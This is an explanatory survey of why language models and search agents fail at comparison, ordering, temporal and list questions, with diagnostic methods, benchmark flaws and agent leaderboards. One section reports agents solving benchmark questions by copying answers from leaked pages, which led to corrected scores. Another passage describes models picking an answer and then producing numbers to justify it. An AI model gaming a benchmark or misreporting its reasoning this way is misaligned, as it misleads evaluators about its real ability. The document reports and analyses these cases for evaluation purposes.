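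They then divided a model's accuracy when an influence pointed to the correct answer by its accuracy when the influence pointed to the wrong one. If a model is right 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the ratio is 2.

| Influence | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, and the largest influence of the three in every model |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
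| Association with words like "longest" | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | about 1.5 in the largest models |

These ratios don't show how many mistakes popularity causes on ordinary questions, where the more popular entity is often the larger one. The order in which a question mentions the entities is unrelated to the correct answer, so a test should ask each question in both orders, as Lehmann and colleagues did. A model that always chooses the first entity then scores exactly 50%.

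The largest models relied more on the numbers they recalled when those numbers were accurate or far apart, while the smallest models relied on them almost equally in all cases. This explains why Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could recall the numbers more accurately than some much larger models but do worse at comparing them.

Written reasoning raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their answers still didn't always match the numbers they gave. In some of the responses the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. Others reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer, so the test doesn't show how well the models would do with a higher limit.

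*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how these habits develop during training. One example question is whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in the training text. Early in training, models tend to choose the country they have seen more often. Later they choose by position in the question, and only after that, if at all, by area.

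The early models chose the country that appears more often in the text, even when asked for the smaller one. This is a reasonable first guess for the larger country, because countries that appear more often also tend to be larger. At the first available checkpoint of OLMo-2 32B, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in eight of nine tasks that asked for the lower value, where the more frequent entity is usually wrong.

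| OLMo-2 model | When it began to compare areas |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | never |
| 7 billion | never |
| 13 billion | after about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32 billion | after about 400 billion tokens |

The two larger models learned this from ordinary text, without special training on comparisons. This is further evidence against a limit that applies to all language models.

To test whether the training data causes these phases, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on different mixtures of text. When all countries appeared about equally often, the preference for frequent ones was weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. The models never learned the task when comparison sentences made up 0.01% of the training data, but they did at 0.1%. The comparison sentences had the same wording as the test questions and covered the same countries, so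 the models may have memorised some of the answers.

### Ordering more than two

Ordering several things gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Four events form six pairs, and a model that judged each pair correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only about 74% of the time. Models may not sort this way, but Yu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Qwen3 made far more errors when ordering four events than when comparing two.

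These questions remain hard even when the relevant text is in the prompt. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports F1 scores for questions about collections of social media posts. Scores reached 0.887 on questions about whether something appears in the posts, but closed-source models averaged only about 0.55 on comparison questions. In QO-Bench, supplying the supporting articles doubled recall on ordering questions, so missing evidence explains many of those failures. Even with the articles, the model still missed about 40% of the answers.

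## How can one tell what caused a wrong answer?

A system that names the wrong mountain as Washington's fourth highest may have missed a mountain, used a wrong height or ranked the mountains incorrectly, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers usually look for causes by reading a sample of failures and grouping them. ComQA's error table mostly groups them by question type, while other studies group them by the stage of the system that failed, the kind of mistake or the system's behaviour.

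### Four studies, four sets of categories

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Framework based Query Generation for Temporal Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, sorted the failures of their system, SF-TQA, by stage. SF-TQA recognises the entities and time conditions in a question, builds candidate queries and ranks them. They examined 100 questions on which its F1 was below 1. Some came from TempQuestions, which SF-TQA answered using Freebase, and the others from TimeQuestions, which it answered using Wikidata. They used "incomplete knowledge" for failures where the knowledge base lacked something needed for the full answer, such as the date of an event.

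In *TIARA*, Shu, Yu and colleagues (2022) also sorted errors by stage. Their system retrieves relevant parts of Freebase, and a language model then writes the query. The most common error was failing to find the right entity. For example, the system missed "volt per metre" in "what is the unit of volt per metre?"

Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023), in *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, sorted wrong answers by the kind of mistake. They gave GPT-3.5 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions written to require two Wikipedia paragraphs, and it got 70 wrong from memory. In one factual error, it gave the wrong length for a canal. In one inference error, it said that the band Muse has more members than The Raconteurs, although it also said that Muse has three and The Raconteurs four.

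Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, sorted search agents' failures by behaviour. Their 320 Chinese questions are about information that changes often, such as the weather. A program fetches each gold answer from a website during the test. In 20% of the failed runs, the agent relied on search snippets without opening the page. In 15% it read only part of a page, and in 10% it used a poor source.

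| Study | System | Failures examined | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, TempQuestions | SF-TQA | probably 50 | incomplete knowledge 38%, ranking 26%, condition not covered 14%, recognition 12%, faulty gold answer 10% |
| Ding and colleagues, TimeQuestions | SF-TQA | probably 50 | recognition 36%, incomplete knowledge 34%, condition not covered 20%, faulty gold answer 8%, ranking 2% |
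| Shu and colleagues | TIARA | 50 | entity retrieval 46%, query syntax 26%, wrong relation or class 12%, other 10%, faulty gold answer 6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 70 | factual 66%, comprehension 16%, inference 10%, wrong level of detail 9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | eight search agents | over 7,000 runs | retrieval and scanning 45%, hallucination and logic 25%, temporal misalignment 20% |

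The shares in this table depend on the dataset as well as the system, so one can't conclude from them that entity retrieval is a bigger problem than time, or that incomplete knowledge matters less than it used to. Ranking caused 26% of SF-TQA's failures on one dataset and 2% on the other, a difference Ding and colleagues attribute to TempQuestions having too few training examples.

Some causes of error also can't occur in certain studies. GPT-3.5 didn't search, so it couldn't fail at retrieval. The questions in GrailQA, the dataset in the TIARA study, were generated from Freebase queries, so Freebase should nearly always contain the expected answer. Incomplete knowledge would therefore rarely cause errors there for any system. *MissDiag* (2026) argues that "incomplete knowledge" is itself too broad a category, and distinguishes what kind of knowledge is missing from how the system responds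 to the gap.

The studies also define failure differently. SF-TQA fails if it leaves one name out of a long list. GPT-3.5 failed when it gave "author" as the profession shared by Kobo Abe and Agatha Christie because the gold answer was "playwright", though many graders would accept "author".

Many failures could fit several categories, as in ComQA's error table. One of Zhou and colleagues' questions gives the date in October 2025 when an institute opened in an unnamed city, then asks which exhibitions start "this month" at the city's museum. An agent answering in January 2026 looked for exhibitions in October 2025 instead. This is a temporal error in a nested question, and it also made the agent search for the wrong thing.

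An error type's share of all failures can rise even as the number of those errors falls, because the shares in a study add up to 100%. GPT-3.5 made 46 factual errors on 200 questions and GPT-4 made 37 on the same questions, but factual errors rose from 66% of all failures to 73%. The number of factual errors per 100 questions, which fell from 23 to 18.5, would be easier to compare.

The samples are also less informative than they look. TIARA's 46% comes from 50 failures, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The 7,000 agent runs come from only 320 questions. Eight models attempted each question on six days, so one badly worded question could account for dozens of failures. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the runs, and the shares they report add up to only 90%.

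Sorting failures by question type and by stage can also point to different weaknesses in the same system. TIARA's F1 on GrailQA was 69.0 for superlatives and between 81 and 84 for counts, comparatives and questions with no such operation. A developer would work on superlatives if given only these scores, but on finding entities if given only the error table. Counting failures by type and stage together would show whether superlative questions fail in finding the entity or in building the query, but this would take far more than 50 failures.

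### Five tests on one failed question

Experiments can separate the causes of wrong answers better than reading the wrong answers can. For example, one TDBench question is who was president of the host country of the 7th Winter Olympics. Italy hosted those Games from 26 January to 5 February 1956, when Giovanni Gronchi was president. A system might answer Luigi Einaudi, whose term had ended in May 1955.

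| Test | What the system receives | If it now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the sub-questions alone | "Where and when did the 7th Winter Olympics take place?" and, separately, "Who was president of Italy in January 1956?" | It had the facts but failed to combine them | It lacks a fact or can't recall it |
| Supply the evidence | The original question, a sentence about the Games and a list of Italian presidents with dates | It probably lacked a fact or had the wrong passages | It misread the question or the evidence, or compared the dates wrongly |
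| Supply the sub-answers | The original question and "The Games took place in Italy in early 1956" | It had failed to find the country or date, or to use them | The problem is in finding the president for that date |
| Allow written reasoning or a query tool | The original question and room to write out steps, or a database of Games and presidents | It couldn't do the steps internally, or its own facts were wrong | It has the wrong plan, or the database has a wrong date |
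| Reword the question | "Who was head of state of the country that hosted the 7th Winter Olympics, at the time of the Games?" | The original wording misled it | The wording is probably not the cause |

Before running any of these tests, researchers should ask the original question several more times. If a system gets a question right half the time, asking again after a wrong answer will produce a right one half the time, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of the test. In the study of search agents, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 30.1% to 41.6% in one day, although the correct answers and the web pages may also have changed.

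Zheng and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's 46 factual errors by asking a sub-question about the missing fact, then repeating the original question in the same conversation. In six cases the model got both right, and they concluded that it had known the fact but failed to recall it. But the answer to the sub-question was still in the conversation when the model tried the original question again, so its original error may have come from trouble combining facts instead of recalling them.

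They attributed the other 40 errors to facts the model had never memorised. Their test can't establish this, because they define a memorised fact as one that at least one prompt can elicit, and they tried only a few prompts. Yu and colleagues asked for each fact in four wordings for a similar reason. Calderon and colleagues distinguish an encoding failure, where the model hasn't stored the fact, from a recall failure, where it has stored the fact but can't produce it even with thinking. A failed sub-question doesn't show which of the two occurred.

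*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test of whether a model that answered wrongly had stored the right answer. The model is given the answer's first token, and if it completes "Gio" as "Giovanni Gronchi", it had probably stored the name. Because any first token narrows the choice, the test also includes wrong first tokens that are about as likely.

One way to check whether a model lacked a fact is to supply it and ask again. When Zheng and colleagues supplied the relevant facts, GPT-3.5's failures fell from 70 to 14. Comprehension errors fell from 11 to 1, so evidence can also clarify a question, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the model lacked a fact. The amount of text also matters. On 500 other HotpotQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 58% without help, 73% with only the relevant sentences and 60% with the whole Wikipedia sections that contained them. A model can therefore fail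 this test because it didn't find the right sentence in the prompt.

**Sub-answers.** Zhou and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough version of this test. In one question, a model must give Beijing's average temperature over the past three days. A harder version replaces "Beijing" with a description of the city that hosted a certain summit. The eight models averaged 41.2% on questions that name the entity and 37.0% on those that describe it. Most failures on the harder questions seem to come from difficulty finding current information, which both versions require. But there are only 109 harder questions to 154 easier ones, so the two sets don't fully match. The models averaged 41.8% on questions with yet another step, slightly more than on the easiest ones, which also suggests that the sets differ in other ways. Comparing only questions that exist in every version would be more reliable.

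**Written reasoning** was the decisive test on SOCRATES, where GPT-4o rarely combined facts it knew unless it could write out the steps. The test works best after the model has answered the sub-questions without reasoning. Otherwise, as Calderon and colleagues point out, reasoning may help the model recall a fact it couldn't produce directly, or reach the answer by an educated guess.

Rewording the instructions can test a possible cause. Zhou and colleagues suspected that agents failed the questions with one added step because they confused a past date with the current one, so they added a warning about this to the instructions. Accuracy on those questions was 40.4% with the warning and had been 40.2% without it five days earlier. That is little support for their explanation, though they take it as confirmation. Their other experiment is more convincing, because changing only the instructions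 raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 16.0% to 30.6%. Most of that gain came from a reminder that the question was about current information.

Rewording can also show that a question has two readings. Italy's prime minister is formally the President of the Council of Ministers, a post Antonio Segni held in early 1956. If a system answered Segni to the original question and Gronchi to the version with "head of state", it had the facts right both times.

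### Questions that need only one step

All these tests work only if the question requires the steps it seems to. In the standard form of HotpotQA, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine two. It still scored an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the leaderboard at the time.

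One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. The model is meant to identify the bonobo from the reserve, then find the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it gives the former name, so the model can answer without any information about the reserve.

People can take such shortcuts too. On 200 nested questions, graduate students scored an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when the researchers removed one of the two paragraphs that contained the evidence. Min and colleagues then classified 100 nested questions by what they actually required.

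| What the question required | Share |
|---|---|
| Two steps | 27% |
| One step, because the irrelevant paragraphs offered no plausible alternative | 35% |
| One step, because part of the question was enough to identify the answer | 26% |
| One step, because a single sentence had all the facts | 8% |
| Unclear, because the gold answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

Comparison questions were harder to answer with a shortcut. On those that clearly needed two facts, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the model's F1 was 54.5, close to chance.

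Using more misleading paragraphs helped only partly. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs that the model found plausible, its F1 fell to 46.8, but training on similar paragraphs brought it back up to 60.1. Searching all of Wikipedia was a better safeguard, with the model scoring 38.4 and the best system 48.9.

This affects how to read the ChatGPT study, which used HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 answered from memory, so weak paragraphs couldn't help it, but the questions behind the 26% and 8% in the table would still need only one step. Having so many of these questions gives a model fewer chances to fail at combining facts, which may be one reason only 7 of the 70 failures were inference errors. Supplying the evidence makes shortcuts easier still, because a few relevant sentences may contain only one name of the right type.

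### Wrong, incomplete and outdated gold answers

Sometimes a system's correct answer is marked wrong because the gold answer is wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 knowledge-base datasets by hand, with two reviewers for each. On average, only 57% passed.

| Dataset | Questions checked | Passed |
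|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 60 | 98.7% |
| WebQuestionsSP | 100 | 52.0% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.3% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% |

WebQuestionsSP (a version of WebQuestions with added queries) and ComplexWebQuestions matter most because about 30 systems published between 2022 and 2025 used one or both. Of the other 43% of questions, some have false gold answers, some are ambiguous, such as "What does George Wilson do for a living?", and some have no factual answer. The rates for individual datasets are rough because most are based on only 60 questions, and the paper gives MetaQA's as 20% in one place and 25% in another.

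Some of the gold answers contain the same mistakes researchers look for in systems. The gold answer to "Who is the daughter of Bill Clinton married to?" is Chelsea Clinton, so a system that stops at the bridge entity gets full credit and one that answers Marc Mezvinsky gets none. Another question is which actor from *The Hospital* was born in the same country as Albert Einstein. The gold answer is George C. Scott, who was born in the United States, so he meets only the first condition.

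Incomplete gold answers penalise systems that find every correct answer, and this probably happened to AQQU on WebQuestions. One dataset lists only the lion as a supporter of the British coat of arms, so a system that answers "lion and unicorn" gets lower precision than one that answers only "lion".

Other gold answers were once correct but are now out of date. WebQuestionsSP lists Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, but he left office in 2016. According to *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), this problem was worst in BoolQ, a relatively old benchmark of yes/no questions. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B lost credit this way more often than the other models tested, probably because they had learned more recent facts. An outdated benchmark could therefore rank an older model above a newer one that is right more often.

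Carefully checking a benchmark's answers helps. For CRAG, Yang and colleagues had two people review each web-based answer and a third settle disagreements. Their checks changed 5% of the answers, then another 2%.

### Two readings and one gold answer

Ambiguity can limit scores even on the simplest questions. SimpleQuestions has 108,442 questions that each require one Freebase fact. Its annotators saw a fact and wrote a question for it, without checking whether the question also fitted other facts. A system is marked correct only if it chooses the same entity and relation as the annotator.

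*SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved* (Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer, 2018) gives the example "who wrote gulliver's travels?" Freebase has a book, a television miniseries and two films with that title. The gold answer is the writer of the miniseries, but the question could also refer to the book.

"SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved" found more than one valid reading for 33.9% of the questions in the SimpleQuestions dataset. A system that always chose the most common reading would be right on a little over half of these, for a total of 85.2% if it answered all the other questions correctly. Another 1.8% of questions don't mention their subject at all, as in "Which book is written about?", which lowers the estimated ceiling to 83.4%. The paper's own system scored 78.1%, or 91.5% when any valid reading counted, so most of its apparent errors were reasonable interpretations.

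A year later, Zhao, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Question Answering with Subgraph Ranking and Joint-Scoring*, reported 85.4%, above the ceiling. They counted a question as correct if the final answer matched, even if the system had chosen a different entity or relation. For example, it found the right novel published by Arkham House, but through a different relation. It chose the gold relation only 77.0% of the time, so it would probably have stayed below the ceiling under the original scoring. Of its errors, 41% didn't come from choosing the wrong entity or relation, and the main cause of these was still ambiguous questions, such as "Name a species of fish."

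### The highest score a perfect system can get

If a share e of the gold answers is wrong, a system that always gives the true answer can score at most 1 − e. With 5% wrong, that is 95%. For a system that is right with probability a, independently of the errors in the gold answers, the expected score is about

score = a(1 − e)

This assumes that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong gold answer. The share of apparent failures in which the system was right is then ae / (1 − a(1 − e)). With 5% of gold answers wrong:

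| True accuracy | Measured score | Apparent failures | Failures in which the system was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 43.0% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 5.9% | 83% |

A few wrong gold answers hardly affect the error analysis of a weak system, but they can account for most of the failures of a very good one. The better the system, the more important it is to check the gold answer before looking for any other cause.

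A real system can beat this ceiling by reproducing the errors in the gold answers. TIARA had an F1 of 76.7 on WebQuestionsSP and 78.5 on GrailQA, although only 52% and 30% of their questions passed the audit. Partial credit explains some of the gap, and some flawed questions still have a predictable answer. But TIARA also queries Freebase, the source of the gold answers, and learns from training questions with the same flaws. If Freebase lists Humala as president of Peru, a correct query returns Humala and gets full marks, while a language model that names the current president is marked wrong.

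To avoid such errors, Zhang and colleagues built KGQAGen-10k, a dataset of 10,787 questions, and kept a question only if a Wikidata query returned the expected answer. In a sample of 300, 96.3% passed their audit. GPT-4o correctly answered 54.2% of the test questions from memory and 84.9% when given the relevant facts. If 3.7% of the test questions were also flawed, and GPT-4o was marked wrong on all of them, those flaws would explain about a quarter of the 15.1% it missed even with the facts.

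## What do written reasoning, search and code repair?

An agent is a language model that can take several actions before it answers, such as searching the web, opening pages or running short programs, and use each result to decide what to do next. Many of the failures in the earlier sections arose because the model had to combine facts without writing them down, rely on what it learned in training or sort a long list from memory, and an agent doesn't have to do any of these.

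### One question in five steps

"Which film by the director of *Jaws* had won the most Oscars when the Berlin Wall fell?" is nested, temporal and superlative at once. An agent can answer it in five steps:

1. Split the question into simpler ones: who directed *Jaws*, when the Wall fell, which films that director had made by then, and how many Oscars each had won by then.
2. Search for each part. The first two searches give Steven Spielberg and 9 November 1989, which the agent needs for the other two.
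3. Put the films, dates and awards in a table.
4. Run a short program that removes the later awards and sorts the films by the number left.
5. Check the list of films against a second source, and the winner against every condition in the question.

The table might look like this. Spielberg's other films up to 1989 had won no Oscars. The last two rows show what the date filter removes.

| Film | Ceremony | Competitive Oscars | Special awards |
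|---|---|---|---|
| Jaws | March 1976 | 3 | 0 |
| Close Encounters of the Third Kind | April 1978 | 1 | 1 |
| Raiders of the Lost Ark | March 1982 | 4 | 1 |
| E.T. | April 1983 | 4 | 0 |
| Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom | March 1985 | 1 | 0 |
| Indiana Jones and the Last Crusade | March 1990 | 1 | 0 |
| Schindler's List | March 1994 | 7 | 0 |

If the agent leaves out the date, the program returns *Schindler's List*. If the agent includes it, the answer depends on whether the special award *Raiders of the Lost Ark* received for sound effects editing counts as an Oscar. If it does, *Raiders* wins with five. Otherwise it ties with *E.T.* at four.

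| Step | Failure it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The model has to find Spielberg and use the result without writing his name | The agent leaves a condition out |
| Search | A fact is missing from the model's memory or out of date | The agent misses a film, or stops too early |
| Table | The model knows a value but doesn't use it | A value is wrong, or one film appears under two names |
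| Code | The model compares dates or sorts films incorrectly | The program sorts wrong values, or hides a tie |
| Check | The answer breaks one of the conditions | The second source has the same gap, or the question has two readings |

Leading agents still made such errors in early 2026. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked in *DeepSearchQA* which EU country without a Mediterranean coast transported the least freight in 2022, counting only countries that used all five kinds of transport. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent found the right candidates but not their freight figures, so it estimated the figures and ranked the countries incorrectly. Sorting the countries with code would not have helped, because the estimates would still have been wrong.

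Another question was which botanists with papers in the Sherardian Library in Oxford had never been Sherardian Professor of Botany. GPT-5 Pro found the botanists but returned the whole list without removing the professors. This is the same error as the dropped constraint of 2018, though GPT-5 Pro could write out its reasoning and search. On a question about airport delays, the same model found a spreadsheet that seemed to have all the data, reported that it couldn't open Excel files and stopped. A tool for running code would probably have fixed this second failure.

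The practice of splitting a question into simpler ones predates agents. Press and colleagues, who defined the compositionality gap in 2022, proposed self-ask prompting to narrow it. Their prompt contained worked examples in which the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. Because each follow-up question is separate text, a program can also send it to a search engine and insert the result.

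Newer agents get much looser instructions. In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) told their agents to break a query into smaller parts "if necessary" and to try again if the information was incomplete. The agents often produced an incomplete set of sub-questions, and many gave up after one failed search instead of changing the search terms.

### BrowseComp: one hidden answer

OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test for agents that search the web, in April 2025. Each of its 1,266 questions sets several conditions for a single answer that is hard to find but easy to check. In one, the agent must name a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, is known for his humour, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, and had a TV show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. Thousands of characters meet at least one of these conditions, but once an agent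 guesses Plastic Man, a few searches can confirm that he meets them all.

The early scores below come from Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard that collects published results.

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no browsing | April 2025 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | April 2025 | 1.9% |
| o1, no browsing | April 2025 | 9.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | April 2025 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 77.9% |
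| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 90.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |

Browsing alone added only 1.3 percentage points to GPT-4o's score. The model o1, which reasons in writing but couldn't search, scored five times as high as GPT-4o with browsing. Deep Research could do both, but OpenAI had also trained it for questions of this kind, so we can't tell from its lead how much combining reasoning and search contributes.

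OpenAI reported the 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra alongside 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,266 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the order of these three could be due to chance. Systems with several agents have scored higher. Steel.dev's October 2026 leaderboard lists 92.2% for four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in parallel and 93.3% for a group of Claude Mythos 5 agents. A single Claude Mythos 5 agent scored 88.0%.

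Astra's score on BrowseComp is high enough that errors in the gold answers start to matter. If 5% of the gold answers were wrong, more than half of Astra's apparent failures would be correct answers.

### How much of the gain comes from searching more?

OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* describes a test that separates the search budget from the model. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models and search engines, held the model fixed and changed how many turns it could take. The results for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine were:

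| Turns allowed | Correct | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | $0.14 | 48 seconds |
| 5 | 66.5% | $0.51 | 1.6 minutes |
| 25 | 89.0% | $0.99 | 1.9 minutes |

The model saw only excerpts from the search results and couldn't open whole pages or run code. An agent can therefore do most of what BrowseComp requires by repeatedly searching and reading a little. This makes sense because questions with one hidden answer rarely require sorting or counting.

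The one-turn score probably understates what a single search can do. In the one short run that OpenRouter published, about the Plastic Man question, the model used its turn on two searches and never gave an answer. The number of turns allowed also changes which model scores best. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.3% with one turn, ahead of Opus 5, and 82.4% with 25 turns, behind it. A much cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached 77.0% with 25 turns for about 8 cents a question, though it was tested on only 100 questions.

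A long search can also produce more text than a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes context compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. Opus 4.6 did this every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 10 million. Most questions didn't need the full allowance, but raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens clearly improved its score on the hardest ones. The benefit depends on the model, since the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit.

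Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 did better on BrowseComp with its thinking mode turned off. This is consistent with the finding that models combine facts much better in writing, because an agent that has searched for the bridge entity has already written it down.

### Why Anthropic lowered a score

In March 2026, Anthropic reduced Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73%. An improved check for cheating had found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way, and Anthropic marked them as wrong without rerunning them.

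The check found 11 such questions for a version with several agents. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked the answers and reran the questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In both cases the correction amounts to three questions out of 1,266.

Leaks therefore explain almost none of the rise from 51.5% to over 90%, if other companies' systems found them about as rarely as Anthropic's did. But the check has missed cases before and may still be missing some, and Anthropic re-verified only its best single-agent result.

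OpenAI encrypted the BrowseComp dataset to keep it out of training data. OpenRouter argues that memorised answers are little help anyway, because the test depends on live searches. But an agent searching for evidence can find a web page that discusses a question and its answer, then copy the answer even if the model never saw the question in training. The risk grows as more people write about the test, so a score from late 2026 needs more checking than one from 2025. Anthropic's method of blocking the leak and asking again is better than marking the answer wrong, because it shows whether the agent could have answered without the leak.

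### Why finding all the answers is harder

An agent looking for a single character, such as Plastic Man, can stop as soon as it finds one who meets every condition. An agent listing every Spielberg film that won an Oscar has no such sign that it is finished, because when a search returns nothing new, the list may be complete or the agent may have searched in the wrong place.

Mistakes along the way also do more harm when the question asks for a list. With a single answer, an agent can follow ten false leads and still be right. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding the answer, and the agent can recognise it, ten independent attempts succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Combining ten attempts at a list fills gaps, but it also collects the wrong entries from all ten.

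A long answer gives an agent more chances to fail, too. If errors are independent, the chances of a perfect table are:

| Share of values correct | 10 values | 100 values | 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

### WideSearch: a whole table without an error

Almost all the tasks in WideSearch, a benchmark by Wong and colleagues, require such long answers. It has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, based on real users' requests. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025 with its date, name, country, city and venue. The gold answer has 533 rows, or 2,665 values. Gold answers average 939 values for the English tasks and 2,001 for the Chinese ones.

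A task counts as a success only if the output table matches the gold table completely, so one missing concert or wrong venue makes it a failure. Wong and colleagues therefore also report F1 for individual values. The results table shows averages over four runs for the agents.

| System | Perfect tables | F1 for values | Searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, one agent | 4.5% | 52.6 | 13 |
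| OpenAI o3, several agents | 5.1% | 57.3 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one agent | 2.3% | 57.9 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6% | 62.2 | 28 |
| One person | 20.0% | 82.4 | – |

The best system scored 5.1%. The human score of 20% means four tasks out of 20, from ten people who did two each. They could take as long as they liked and use any tool, including AI assistants. In a separate study of 100 tasks, people needed 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task on average, while o3 opened only six pages on its own and 16 with several agents. Stopping early must explain part of the difference.

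The agents of 2025 mostly returned too few answers, and their recall was well below their precision in every part of the benchmark. On ComQA, by contrast, QUINT and AQQU ignored conditions and returned too many answers.

Wong and colleagues also gave one model, Kimi K2, up to 128 attempts at each task. When only the best attempt at each task was counted, its F1 for values rose to nearly 80, but fewer than 20% of the tables were perfect. They conclude that the difficulty is getting every fact right rather than finding a single fact.

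That conclusion is fair, but the all-or-nothing score may exaggerate the problem. A language model judged the values that had no exact match, and the whole grading procedure agreed with human graders 98.0% of the time. If some of the disagreements are correct values marked wrong, a flawless table of 1,000 values could easily fail, unless those errors are concentrated in a few tables. Errors in the gold tables would also make correct answers fail. If one gold value in every thousand were wrong, about 63% of 1,000-value tables would contain an error, and a fully correct answer could not match them.

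The tested models all date from 2025, so 5.1% is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) reports a lower average, 2.39%, for agents of the same period on tasks that require both a long chain of searches and a large collection of facts.

### DeepSearchQA: shorter lists, higher scores

Google's DeepSearchQA has 900 questions in 17 fields. A typical one asks for every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles vaccination rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Some questions have a single answer, but those that require a list account for most of the difficulty.

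An answer is fully correct if it contains everything in the gold answer and nothing else. The main score is F1, averaged over the questions. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the gold answer, and Gupta and colleagues removed ambiguous questions.

| System | Date | Fully correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | January 2026 | 66.1% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | January 2026 | 65.2% | 79.0 |
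| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 24.0% | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | February 2026 | – | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | February 2026 | – | 92.5 |

Of the Gemini agent's answers, 10.3% had every correct item plus at least one wrong one, and about 13.7% had some correct items but missed part of the gold answer. Another 10% had nothing right. Leaving items out was only slightly more common than adding extra ones, unlike on WideSearch.

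Running the Gemini agent eight times per question raised the share of questions answered fully correctly from 67.2% to 85.7%. If this counts a question as solved when any of the eight answers is right, a user would still need a way to identify the right one. When the answer is a list, this is nearly as hard as answering the question.

The model and the tools may both have contributed to the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, since the test setups differed. Kaggle, a company that hosts data competitions, ran the January tests. Anthropic ran its own test of Opus 4.6, with search, page reading, code, context compaction and up to 10 million tokens per question.

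A later test allows a closer comparison between finding one answer and finding all of them. In August 2026, OpenRouter tested Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns and the Parallel search engine. Its accuracy was 77.0% on DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists, and 86.3% on BrowseComp, which asks for single answers. The 9-point difference is consistent with complete lists being harder, and it appears even though BrowseComp's questions were chosen to be unusually difficult to search for. However, this is only one comparison, and the two tests ask about different things.

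### Company records without a calculator

All these tests use the public web, where someone may already have published the list or total that a question asks for. Private company records rarely include such ready-made answers. For *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional financial technology company and put its sales records, support tickets and recorded calls in simulated versions of three commercial products. Nine models each answered 33 questions about the company three times, and a program computed the gold answers from the records.

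| Kind of question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple filtering | 92.6% |
| Combining several systems | 39.6% |
| Ranking and order | 11.1% |
| Temporal | 7.4% |
| Superlative | 6.2% |
| Multi-hop | 3.7% |

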